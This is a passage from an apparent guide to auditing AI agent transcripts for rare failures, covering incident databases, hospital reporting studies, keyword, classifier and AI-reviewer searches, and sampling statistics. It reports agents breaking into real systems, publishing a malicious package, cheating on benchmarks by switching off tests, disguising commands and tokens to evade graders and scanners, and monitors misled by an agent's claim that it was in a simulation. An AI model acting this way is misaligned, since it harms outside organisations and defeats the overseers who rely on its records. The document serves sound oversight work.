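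The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies more on software. It scans news articles, groups those about the same event and uses AI to classify and summarise them. Two examples illustrate the problems with counting entries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, but the break-ins it describes took place between April and July. It lists three affected organisations because Anthropic did not publish the fourth incident until September 9. The other, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers blackmail and cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulations and notes that no real-world harm occurred. Anyone who added up entries would count an experiment and a set of real intrusions as one each.

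Incident reports also come in clusters. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's searches, which turned up events dating back to January. Charting these events by publication date would show a sudden surge in the summer of 2026, even though they occurred over seven months. Charting them by date of occurrence would fix this, but it would always undercount the most recent months, because some events from those months would not have been reported yet.

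A researcher would need a count of incidents made without the media to measure how much the media distort these collections. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a partial substitute, because METR explains what it picked the cases from. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR assembled them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of the companies' models. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and participating companies shared the last two anonymously.

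METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating. It kept the 18 that seemed most interesting after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". That is a sensible way to choose examples, but readers can't use the 18 to estimate how often agents cheat or which kind of cheating is most common.

The public cases don't show which company's models misbehave most. Of the 24 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from a single OpenAI blog post, and none from Google or Meta. These counts are much better evidence of which companies publish detailed accounts, because METR included only incidents that a public source described in enough detail. The cases also don't show a trend across Anthropic's models. Thirteen come from the system card for Mythos Preview, seven from that for Opus 4.7 and one from that for Opus 4.6. The counts may differ because some models behaved worse,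 or because Anthropic looked harder or wrote more.

No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been unlikely to enter the collection. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Agents can tamper with their records, as OpenAI's did when they disguised commands in July 2026.

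The collection is good evidence that certain behaviours occur. In 25 of the cases, the agent acted deceptively and also overreached, meaning that it knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of behaviour, from breaking out of sandboxes to discouraging a user from investigating a falsehood, which a reviewer could use directly as search targets.

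### What hospitals found when they checked

Hospitals have relied on staff reports for decades, and researchers have measured how much those reports miss. Classen and colleagues (2011, *Health Affairs*) used three methods to look for adverse events, meaning harm to patients caused by medical care, in the same 795 patient records from three American hospitals. The first was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems. The second was a set of automated indicators that pick out likely complications from the codes hospitals record for each stay. In the third, trained reviewers searched each patient's chart for triggers, such as an order for an antidote or an abnormal test result, and read the surrounding entries to judge whether care had harmed the patient. A doctor then checked their findings.

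The three methods found 393 events. Chart review found 354 of them (90%), the automated indicators 35 (9%) and voluntary reports four (1%). About a third of admissions involved at least one adverse event, so a hospital that relied on its reporting system would have greatly overestimated its own safety. Chart review also misses harm that nobody wrote down. Any events that all three methods missed would push the share captured by reports below 1%.

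The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services started from known harms, rather than from reports, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). In an earlier study, doctors had identified harmful events in the records of 780 patients, a national sample of people on Medicare (the federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65) who left hospital in October 2008. The inspector general's staff asked the hospitals whether anyone had filed a report on each event. The reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of the events.

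The inspector general also asked hospital administrators why the other events were missing. For 62% of all events, staff had not regarded the event as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but in this case had not, and staff had reported the remaining 14%. (The figures exceed 100% because of rounding.) Staff therefore reported about 36% of the events they would have recognised as reportable, or 14 out of every 39. Reminding them to file their reports could at best have raised the total from 14% to 39%. To go further, hospitals had to change what staff thought counted as harm, and the inspector general recommended that federal agencies draw up a list of reportable events. Hospitals also investigated only 28 of 40 reported events, and changed a policy after five.

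These studies are a warning to AI reviewers, but they don't provide a correction factor. Their estimates of the share of harm reported were 1% and 14%, although both concerned patients in American hospitals in the same decade. The studies covered different patients and hospitals, and they matched reports to events in different ways. A company therefore couldn't reliably estimate its true number of failures by multiplying its complaints by 100 or by seven.

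Failure reports are likely to miss a larger share of incidents in AI than in hospitals when the people affected are outsiders. Nurses and doctors know their patients, have training and work in a building with a reporting system. A company whose server an agent has entered may not know that any AI was involved or whom to tell. Reporting may be better for AI faults that users can see at once, because the answer is on their screen, often next to a feedback button. The studies counted only harm to patients, whereas an AI review may also cover cases where an agent broke a rule and hurt nobody, which even fewer people have a reason to report.

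The design applies to AI incident review better than the numbers do. A company can read a set of runs chosen without regard to complaints, list the failures, and check how many of them anyone had reported. This should be easier than in a hospital, where the staff who gave the care also wrote the chart, because an agent's transcript is mostly a machine record and software can help read it. The company would then have its own reporting rate for each kind of failure common enough to appear in the set.

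### What reports find that searches miss

Reports remain valuable because the people who make them don't depend on the reviewer's filters or the operator's logs. The Next Web describes a case from the same contractor platforms on which Anthropic had switched off the logging of flagged requests. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They were using models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for dangerous biology. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it. People were at fault rather than the AI, but the case shows that a single report can expose a problem where monitoring is weak.

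A transcript also covers only what the agent could see, and the agent can be wrong about it. In the PyPI incident, automated scanners began installing Claude's package, and Claude took them for scripted actors in the exercise. According to Anthropic, one scanner belonged to a real security company, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In another of the July incidents, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The organisation that owns such a database is the best source on whose data it was and what harm the exposure caused.

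The third advantage is that people can complain about failures nobody has thought of. A customer can report that the agent cancelled her sister's booking as well as her own, even if nobody has written a search term for that failure. Such complaints could lead a reviewer to some of the 50 unforeseen failures in the invented pool, all of which the filter missed.

### Working from a report back to the run

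A complaint is useful to a log review only if someone can find the run behind it. The operator can make this much easier by giving users a run identifier to quote and by having its agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. Without these, the reviewer has to match the time, the account and the address of the affected system against the logs. A report that matches no run should stay on the list, because it may point to a run that nobody recorded.

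For each report, the reviewer should record when the failure happened, when and how the person noticed it, and when the report arrived. If most reports come from one large customer with an attentive security team, similar failures at smaller customers are probably going unreported. Reviewers can also contact the people affected instead of waiting for them to report. The Philadelphia police found the false tip in their records as soon as they knew to look, and a developer that has a list of the sites its agents contacted can ask the owners to check their own records. This requires working contact details, and on July 30, three days after sending its first notices, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations its models had broken into.

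## Searching by keyword, outcome, classifier or AI reviewer

Searching the logs can find failures that nobody reported because nobody noticed them, such as an intrusion the victim never saw or a false claim of success the user believed. A keyword search looks for particular strings of text. Selection by outcome picks runs by how they ended, such as all runs that failed their task. A classifier scores text for one kind of content, such as hacking. An AI reviewer is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to read a transcript and describe what it finds.

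All of these methods can help reviewers find rare failures in a set of runs too large to read in full. In the invented pool of 100,000 runs, a reviewer would have to read about 167 randomly chosen runs to find each failure, but only five flagged ones. The gain is largest for the rarest behaviour, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not be enough to catch behaviour as infrequent as cheating.

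To investigate the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They ran 12 separate AI searches over the whole set and used about $400,000 worth of model time in all. They concluded that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in that time.

### Keywords

A keyword search takes the fewest resources to run and is the easiest filter to check. It gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why it flagged a run. It works best on text written by software, which doesn't vary its wording. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for standard error messages such as "command not found" and "permission denied". Models vary their wording much more, which is why their guide's search for refusals missed so many.

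To search by keyword, the reviewer also has to know which words the agents use. OpenAI's agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task by illegitimate means, because they expected the grader to disqualify it. Few reviewers would think to search for that word before reading the agents' messages. It helps to read some transcripts, search for terms found in them, and then read again. This widens the search, but only to failures that share some wording with those already found.

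Which strings a reviewer searches for can matter more than how many. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities the agents used. OpenAI later took about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack from the agents' message board, and could trace only a quarter of them to a transcript in the set. Allowing for missed matches, the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

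OpenAI then ran a simpler search for the board's location, followed by the two letters with which agents began their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, and the combined set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Searching for words describing the attack had missed most of the activity, but an agent could hardly use the board without its location appearing in the transcript. A reviewer should look for a string that the behaviour can't avoid producing. OpenAI's search would still miss an agent that coordinated only through other channels, and the agents did use several.

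Encoding can hide text from a keyword search. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 5,000 files on the board, generally encoded and split into fragments, so a search for an ordinary word would find nothing inside them. Agents can also evade a search on purpose. When an automatic scanner began rejecting one agent's uploads because they contained a secret access token, the agent reasoned that it should disguise part of the token.

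### Outcomes

Selecting by outcome requires no reading, because the log already contains the grade, error code or number of steps. Reviewers most often examine the runs that failed. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in more than 400,000 attempts using *UniACE*, a system for running different agent tests under the same conditions. They assign a cause to each failed run, using AI classifiers for much of the sorting. This method is suited to studying why agents fail, but it can't show whether the agents that passed did the work they were supposed to do.

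CAISI searched its past test transcripts for runs in which an agent had passed by cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task was built.

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs that passed by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
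| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Switched off checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (attacks on known security flaws) | Crashed the server with a generic attack instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

Someone who read only failed runs would have found none of these cases. CAISI gives the figures as lower bounds because its search may have missed some. The figures are shares of all runs, so cheating made up a larger share of the passes. For example, if agents had passed 20% of their attempts at CVE-Bench, cheating in 4.8% of all runs would have accounted for 24% of the passes, enough to change a comparison between two models.

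Outcomes are more useful for finding cheating when the reviewer looks for passes that are hard to explain. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. Reviewers can also use tasks that have no honest solution, so that any pass is evidence of cheating. CAISI's *Background* describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

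The test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face accidentally included impossible tasks. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. A reviewer with a list of those tasks could have pulled out every pass on them, but this would have been a poor way to find the attack, because a grade depends on the answer an agent submits and an agent can do serious harm without submitting one. Wijk and colleagues think that the many agents that stopped suddenly on July 12 probably had no chance to submit an answer, so this search would have left their runs among the ordinary failures.

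### Classifiers

A classifier gives each piece of text a score for a fixed category and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false alarms. Some classifiers are small models trained on labelled examples, for instance to detect abusive language. Others are large language models given a short instruction, and these differ from AI reviewers mainly in having a narrower task.

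A classifier that works well on one pool of transcripts can be useless on another. Anthropic ran the transcripts of three of its incidents through classifiers it had built for its products. The classifiers meant to stop customers from hacking with Claude flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. The first flags came within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had reached any real system, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in its hacking tests because they flag so much. They would have caught all three incidents, but they would also have flagged the harmless exercises, so they wouldn't have helped a reviewer choose which runs to read.

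Another of Anthropic's classifiers blocks dangerous actions by coding agents. It would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an unreleased research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and that the classifier had instructions to allow intended exercise activity. An exception that prevents false alarms in harmless runs can also hide a real attack that begins the same way.

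### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can recognise a refusal in any wording and judge whether an action made sense given what came before it. How well it does this depends heavily on what its operator gives it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a prompt that contains the whole transcript, facts about the task such as the grade and the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on the test. The list has examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything else. The reviewer returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to them.

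CAISI developed this design by trial and error. Its reviewers had struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the grade. They had also mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating, and became significantly more reliable when CAISI supplied the intended solution. The "other" category lets reviewers record unforeseen failures, which a keyword search can't do. However, a reviewer given ten detailed examples of known cheating may still give less attention to failures that don't resemble them.

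Averaging the scores of three models, as CAISI does, reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can miss a real case. If one model is certain and gives a 10 while the other two give 2, the average is 4.7, just under CAISI's threshold of 5. When missing a case would have serious consequences, a person should also read the runs where the models strongly disagree. CAISI used such disagreements to find unclear rules in its instructions.

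Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs, can run keyword searches and AI reviewers over thousands of transcripts. It calls both of them scanners. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* divides the work into seven stages:

1. Define the broad question, such as whether the results of a test can be trusted.
2. Organise the transcripts in a database.
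3. Read some of them by hand.
4. Narrow the question to signals that appear in a transcript. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did the agent refuse?"
5. Design the scanner, including which parts of the transcript it will read.
6. Validate it by comparing a subset of its results with the correct answers.
7. Use the results, either to fix an immediate problem or for statistical analysis.

In the sixth stage, somebody has to determine the correct answers. One person is enough for an objective question, such as whether the agent wrote valid code. Judging whether an output was harmful may take several people, because they will sometimes disagree.

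Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this kind of validation on a larger scale in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They used Inspect Scout to build AI reviewers for four flaws in agent tests: leaked answers, broken tools, tasks agents can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. Clear examples were scarce, so the researchers also planted artificial flaws during development. They then froze the reviewers' instructions and compared the results with human grades on 742 transcripts they had set aside.

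The AI reviewers found confirmed problems in five widely used tests, including some that people would have been unlikely to find by reading at random. They also missed problems, and their accuracy varied substantially with the test, the type of flaw and the reviewing model, so recall measured on one kind of log may not hold for another. The human grades were not fully independent, because the graders could see the AI reviewers' output. Seeing that output helps people find flaws they would otherwise overlook, but it may also lead them to agree with the AI's mistakes.

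### Searches in stages

AI reviewers are expensive, so large searches usually start with a cheaper filter. In Anthropic's widest search, Claude reviewed only the transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. A better reviewer could not have found incidents in the transcripts that the scan didn't flag.

When a search has several stages, its overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 90% and the second has a recall of 80% on the runs that reach it. Of the 600 failures in the invented pool, 540 get through the first stage and 432 get through both, which is 72%. If people then read the remaining runs and recognise 95% of the failures, they find about 410, or 68% of the original 600.

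The 72% figure is correct only if the two stages make independent errors, so that the second stage is equally likely to miss a failure whether or not the first would miss it. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the search keeps 80% of the failures. If they never miss the same failure, it keeps 70%. The errors are likely to overlap more than they would by chance, because a failure that leaves little trace is hard for any filter to find. The search then keeps more than 72%, but the failures it loses are disproportionately the ones that leave little trace. A team can avoid assuming independence by measuring the second stage's recall only on failures the first stage kept, then multiplying that by the first stage's recall.

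The first stage should therefore flag generously, and later stages can remove the false alarms. CAISI began with reviewers it called "overzealous", which flagged, for example, any use of internet search.

Filters can also be used in parallel, keeping a run if any of them flags it. Two independent filters with recalls of 90% and 80% would together miss only 2% of failures (10% × 20%), but would leave more runs to read. This makes most sense when the filters look for different things, for example when one scans network addresses and the other is an AI reviewer that reads the model's reasoning.

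Human reviewers at the last stage also miss real cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, for flaws such as opportunities to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who have just dismissed a long series of false alarms may well dismiss a correct warning too, which is a reason to have a second person check a sample of dismissed flags.

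### When the AI reviewer believes the agent

What an agent writes about its own actions can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which examine transcripts after the event, on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and the attack as permitted.

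Anthropic then removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

But hiding the reasoning from every reviewer would not solve the problem. The monitor flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it was causing. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results in that run, perhaps because they didn't clearly show that anyone had been harmed. In Anthropic's figures, the monitor failed on different runs with the reasoning than without it, so a team would have caught all three incidents by running both versions and following up anything either one flagged. That would be expensive, and three incidents are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

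Wijk and colleagues found a related problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. It often adopted an agent's viewpoint uncritically. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had given their approval.

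A second opinion from the same model is therefore weak protection. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them as a reviewer, but were not confident that they would have detected it. They were mainly concerned that the anecdotes it selected and the summaries it wrote had made the agents' behaviour look too innocent, or their coordination too impressive. Even if every relevant run is in the pool, selection bias can occur within the transcripts, because people may see only the passages that an AI reviewer selected as important.

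The wording of the search question also affects which cases it finds. An early search for deception missed the commands that agents had disguised in their own records. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work and then added a search for tampering, which found most of the known cases. The first search may have missed them because the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, while a reviewer asked about deception may look mainly for lies to people. Estimates of how common the behavior was also depended on the definition. Under a narrow definition, about 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering with the grader.

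The AI reviewer's instructions can limit these errors by asking for the action first and the agent's explanation separately. They can also state who is entitled to approve an action, so that the reviewer doesn't count other agents' consent as approval. Splitting a broad category such as deception into specific acts, each with its own search, can also help. People should read some of the original passages, including ones the AI reviewer called harmless, because its summaries will tend to repeat any mistake it made in reading them.

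### Verification bias

A team can greatly overestimate a filter's recall if it checks only the runs the filter flagged, an error statisticians call verification bias. The problem is well known in medicine, where patients who test positive are often sent for a definitive examination such as a biopsy, while those who test negative go home. Doctors then learn about the test's false alarms but seldom about the diseases it missed.

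In the invented pool, reviewers who read only the 2,000 flagged runs would know of only the 400 failures that the filter caught. They would calculate its recall as 400 out of 400, or 100%, when it is really 67%. Any filter that caught at least one failure would also appear to have 100% recall.

The bias also makes the filter look worse than it is on false alarms. The reviewers read 1,600 successful runs, all flagged by mistake, so the filter appears to flag every successful run. In the whole pool, it leaves 97,800 of the 99,400 successful runs (98%) unflagged.

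Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, showed how to correct this. Their method requires checking some of the cases that tested negative. For a log review, the formula is:

recall = (F × p) ÷ (F × p + U × q)

A filter flags F runs and leaves U unflagged. Among the runs that are checked, a share p of the flagged ones and a share q of the unflagged ones are failures. F × p estimates how many failures the filter caught, and U × q estimates how many it missed.

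Suppose the reviewers read all 2,000 flagged runs and a random 4,900 of the 98,000 unflagged ones (one in 20). On average, they will find ten failures among those 4,900.

| Method | Failures counted as caught | Failures counted as missed | Calculated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flagged runs only | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| Check both groups, but simply add up the failures found | 400 | 10 | 98% |
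| Check both groups and apply the correction | 400 | 200 | 67% |

Reading unflagged runs is therefore not enough by itself. The reviewers read every flagged run but only one in 20 unflagged runs, so each missed failure they found represents about 20 in the pool. They found only ten such failures, so the estimate could still be off by a good deal by chance.

The correction assumes that, within the flagged and unflagged groups, a run's chance of being checked does not depend on whether it is a failure. Random selection ensures this, but choosing unflagged runs because they look suspicious does not. Suppose reviewers instead check 500 unflagged runs that drew user complaints and find all 20 loud failures that the filter missed. Applying that 4% failure rate to all 98,000 unflagged runs would give an estimate of 3,920 missed failures and a recall of only 9%.

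Reviewers who want to check some kinds of run more heavily, such as those with complaints, can apply the formula's two terms to each kind separately and then add up the failures caught and missed. This requires random selection within each kind and accurate checking, since an overlooked failure counts as a success. Mohl and colleagues allowed for such misses when planning their study by conservatively assuming that human graders would catch only 80% of flaws.

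Verification bias can also lead a team to reject a better filter. Suppose a team tests a new AI reviewer on the 2,000 runs that the old filter flagged, because those already have human labels. The new reviewer catches 360 of the 400 known failures, so its recall appears to be 90%, while the old filter's appears to be 100%. But if the new reviewer also catches 110 of the 200 failures that the old filter missed, its true recall is 470 of 600, or 78%, compared with 67% for the old filter. CAISI recommends storing human labels so that later versions of a filter can be tested on them. That comparison is fair only if the stored set includes a random sample of runs that the earlier filter did not flag.

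## Drawing a random sample and choosing its size

Every filter depends on someone's idea of what a failure looks like, but in a random sample, chance alone decides which runs people read. The share of failures in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share in the pool, meaning it would be right on average over many samples, though any single estimate may be off. Reviewers can also calculate how likely they are to come across a failure of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of.

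Reviewers who read 2,000 random runs from the hypothetical pool would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 50 unforeseen failures, all of which the filter missed. But they would find far fewer failures in total than if they read the 2,000 flagged runs.

### Making the draw

In a simple random sample, every possible set of runs of the chosen size is equally likely to be selected, so every run in the pool has the same chance of selection. The reviewer numbers the runs, has a computer shuffle the numbers, and reads the runs in the shuffled order until reaching the planned sample size. Saving the shuffled list lets someone else check the draw and lets the team extend the sample later by continuing down the list.

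Shortcuts in drawing the sample can bring back selection bias. The latest 200 runs may all come from one model. Taking every 500th run usually works, but if the scheduler launches 20 tasks in a fixed rotation, all the sampled runs will be attempts at the same task, because 500 is a multiple of 20. Reviewers may also replace a damaged or very long transcript with the next one on the list, which removes difficult runs from the sample. A run that nobody can read should stay in the sample and count as unread.

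A random sample can represent only the transcripts left after exclusions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used about 3,000 transcripts, donated by four research fellows, from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The researchers kept transcripts with more than five turns, removed those of subagents and those longer than 70,000 tokens, and drew 20 of the rest uniformly at random. The length limit made sense there because the transcripts had to fit in an AI judge's context. In an incident review, the same limit would remove the longest runs, and the runs in which Claude attacked real organisations each took at least ten hours.

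### The chance of meeting a rare failure

Let p be the prevalence and n the number of runs in the sample. A random run has a chance of 1 − p of containing no failure, so the chance that all n runs contain none is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the invented pool, where the prevalence of failures is 0.6%, a random sample of 200 has a 70% chance of including at least one failure. The sample size n that gives a 95% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the prevalence, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

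| Prevalence | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Reading time at 15 minutes per run | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7,489 hours | 10% |

A random sample of 299 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that occurs in 1% of runs. If the problem is a tenth as common, reviewers have to read about ten times as many runs for the same chance. The size of the pool hardly matters unless the sample takes up a large part of it, so 299 runs are enough at 1% prevalence whether the pool holds 100,000 runs or 100 million.

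Estimating the failure rate requires reading far more runs than finding one failure does. If a sample of 2,000 runs contains 12 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.3% to 1.0%. The precision depends mainly on the number of failures in the sample. For a margin of error of about a fifth of the rate, reviewers need roughly 96 failures. At a rate of 0.6%, that means reading 16,000 runs.

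Comparing two rare rates is harder still. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a small model before and after extra training in writing secure code. The failure was writing code that compared secret tokens in a way that could leak information through its running time. Two thousand runs of each version typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether the training had helped. Establishing that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand runs in total.

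The proposed shortcut, ALE, reverses the effect of the training until the model fails often, measures the failure rate there, and extrapolates back. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires both versions of the model and the probabilities they assign to each token. It estimates how often a model would fail if run again on the same prompts, so it is useful for following up an incident but can't count the failures in a pool of stored runs.

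### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose reviewers read 200 random runs and find nothing wrong. The highest prevalence reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which an empty sample would be just unlikely enough to rule out. By convention that means a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

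p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of n runs contains no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. For 200 runs the bound is 1.5%, or 1,500 failures in a pool of 100,000. Finding no failures in 200 runs is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 5% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.5%. In the invented pool, which contains 600 failures (0.6%), 30% of random samples of 200 would contain none.

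The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were 1.5%, a sample of 200 runs would contain no cases only about one time in 20. A team that wants to be wrong only one time in 100 can use 4.6 ÷ n, which raises the limit for 200 runs to 2.3%. The approximation is good for samples of more than about 30.

Published results of zero failures are easier to compare when they include an upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study by Schoen and colleagues (2025) that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of one model. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.11% on the misgrading rate, provided the runs were independent and the researchers recognised every case.

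The rule applies to anything counted out of n chances, including the defects a filter catches. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic gate meant to stop bad conversations flagged none of them. Three divided by 23 is about 13%, so the gate's recall for such defects was probably no higher than that.

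### How large a sample Anthropic would have needed

A random sample would have been a very inefficient way to find the six relevant runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's July 2026 pool.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that each run goes back into the pool after someone reads it, so that it could come up again. Real reviewers sample without replacement, and the difference matters when they read a large part of the pool. With N runs in the pool and n in the sample, the first of the six relevant runs is outside the sample with probability (N − n) ÷ N. If it is, N − n − 1 unread places remain among the other N − 1, and so on. The chance of missing all six is:

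(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − 5)/(N − 5)

The probability that a random sample of 1,000 misses all six is 140,006/141,006 × 140,005/141,005 × … × 140,001/141,001, or 0.958. The sample would therefore have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them.

All six fractions are close to the unread share of the pool. The chance of missing all six falls to 5% when that share is the sixth root of 0.05, which is 0.607. Reviewers would therefore have had to read 39% of the pool, or about 55,400 runs. The simpler formula gives about 70,400, which is more than a quarter too high. At 15 minutes per run, reading 55,400 runs would take one person nearly eight years.

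Finding one of Anthropic's six runs would also not have identified all the victims, because the runs came from three incidents. Four belonged to one incident, and each of the other two was a separate incident. A sample of 55,400 would have had an 86% chance of including at least one of those four, but only a 39% chance of including each of the other two. Its chance of including a run from every incident would have been about 13%. Raising that to 95% would have required reading 97% of the pool.

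A random sample could have put an upper limit on the number of runs that contained an incident. If 1,000 random runs had contained none, Anthropic could have said that fewer than about 420 of the 141,006 runs were likely to contain one. That result would not have identified anyone to warn.

### When runs resemble one another

A sample of a thousand runs can contain much less information than its size suggests if many of the runs are attempts at the same task. These attempts involve the same obstacles and opportunities to misbehave, so once a reviewer has seen several, another adds little. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of the total variation between runs that comes from differences between tasks. When ρ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and when it is 1, all runs of a task turn out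 the same.

If a sample contains m runs of each task, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts by coding agents, dividing the total number of observations by the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent observations. For 50 runs of each of 20 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The 1,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 93 independent ones. If none contains a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3.2%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were independent.

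Repeating each task more times would barely help. With 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, any number of repeats is equivalent to at most 100 independent runs. Running each of 500 tasks twice would be equivalent to 833 independent runs.

Researchers have measured correlations both below and far above 0.2. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) analysed 360 runs of an agent, ten on each of 36 facts, and found a correlation of 0.077. Even that gave a design effect of 1.69, raising the runs needed for a comparison from 97 per group to 164. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had agents attempt each question of the GAIA test 64 times and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. In that range, 50 runs of each of 20 tasks would give only as much information as 26 to 63 independent runs.

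These figures describe how often agents gave correct answers, and misbehaviour may cluster more or less strongly than correct answers do. A team can estimate the correlation from its own runs, but the estimate will be poor if there are only a handful of failures.

For a fixed amount of reading, covering more tasks is better than reading more runs of each task. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when results vary five times as much between tasks as between repeated attempts at the same task, 400 runs split evenly over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs split evenly over ten tasks.

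Reviewers need the correction only when they choose some tasks and read many runs of each, or when they want to draw conclusions about tasks outside the pool. If they draw runs one by one from the whole pool and want only that pool's rate, the earlier formulas hold no matter how similar the runs are. The calculation for Anthropic's pool therefore needed no design effect.

### Runs, tasks, environments and moments

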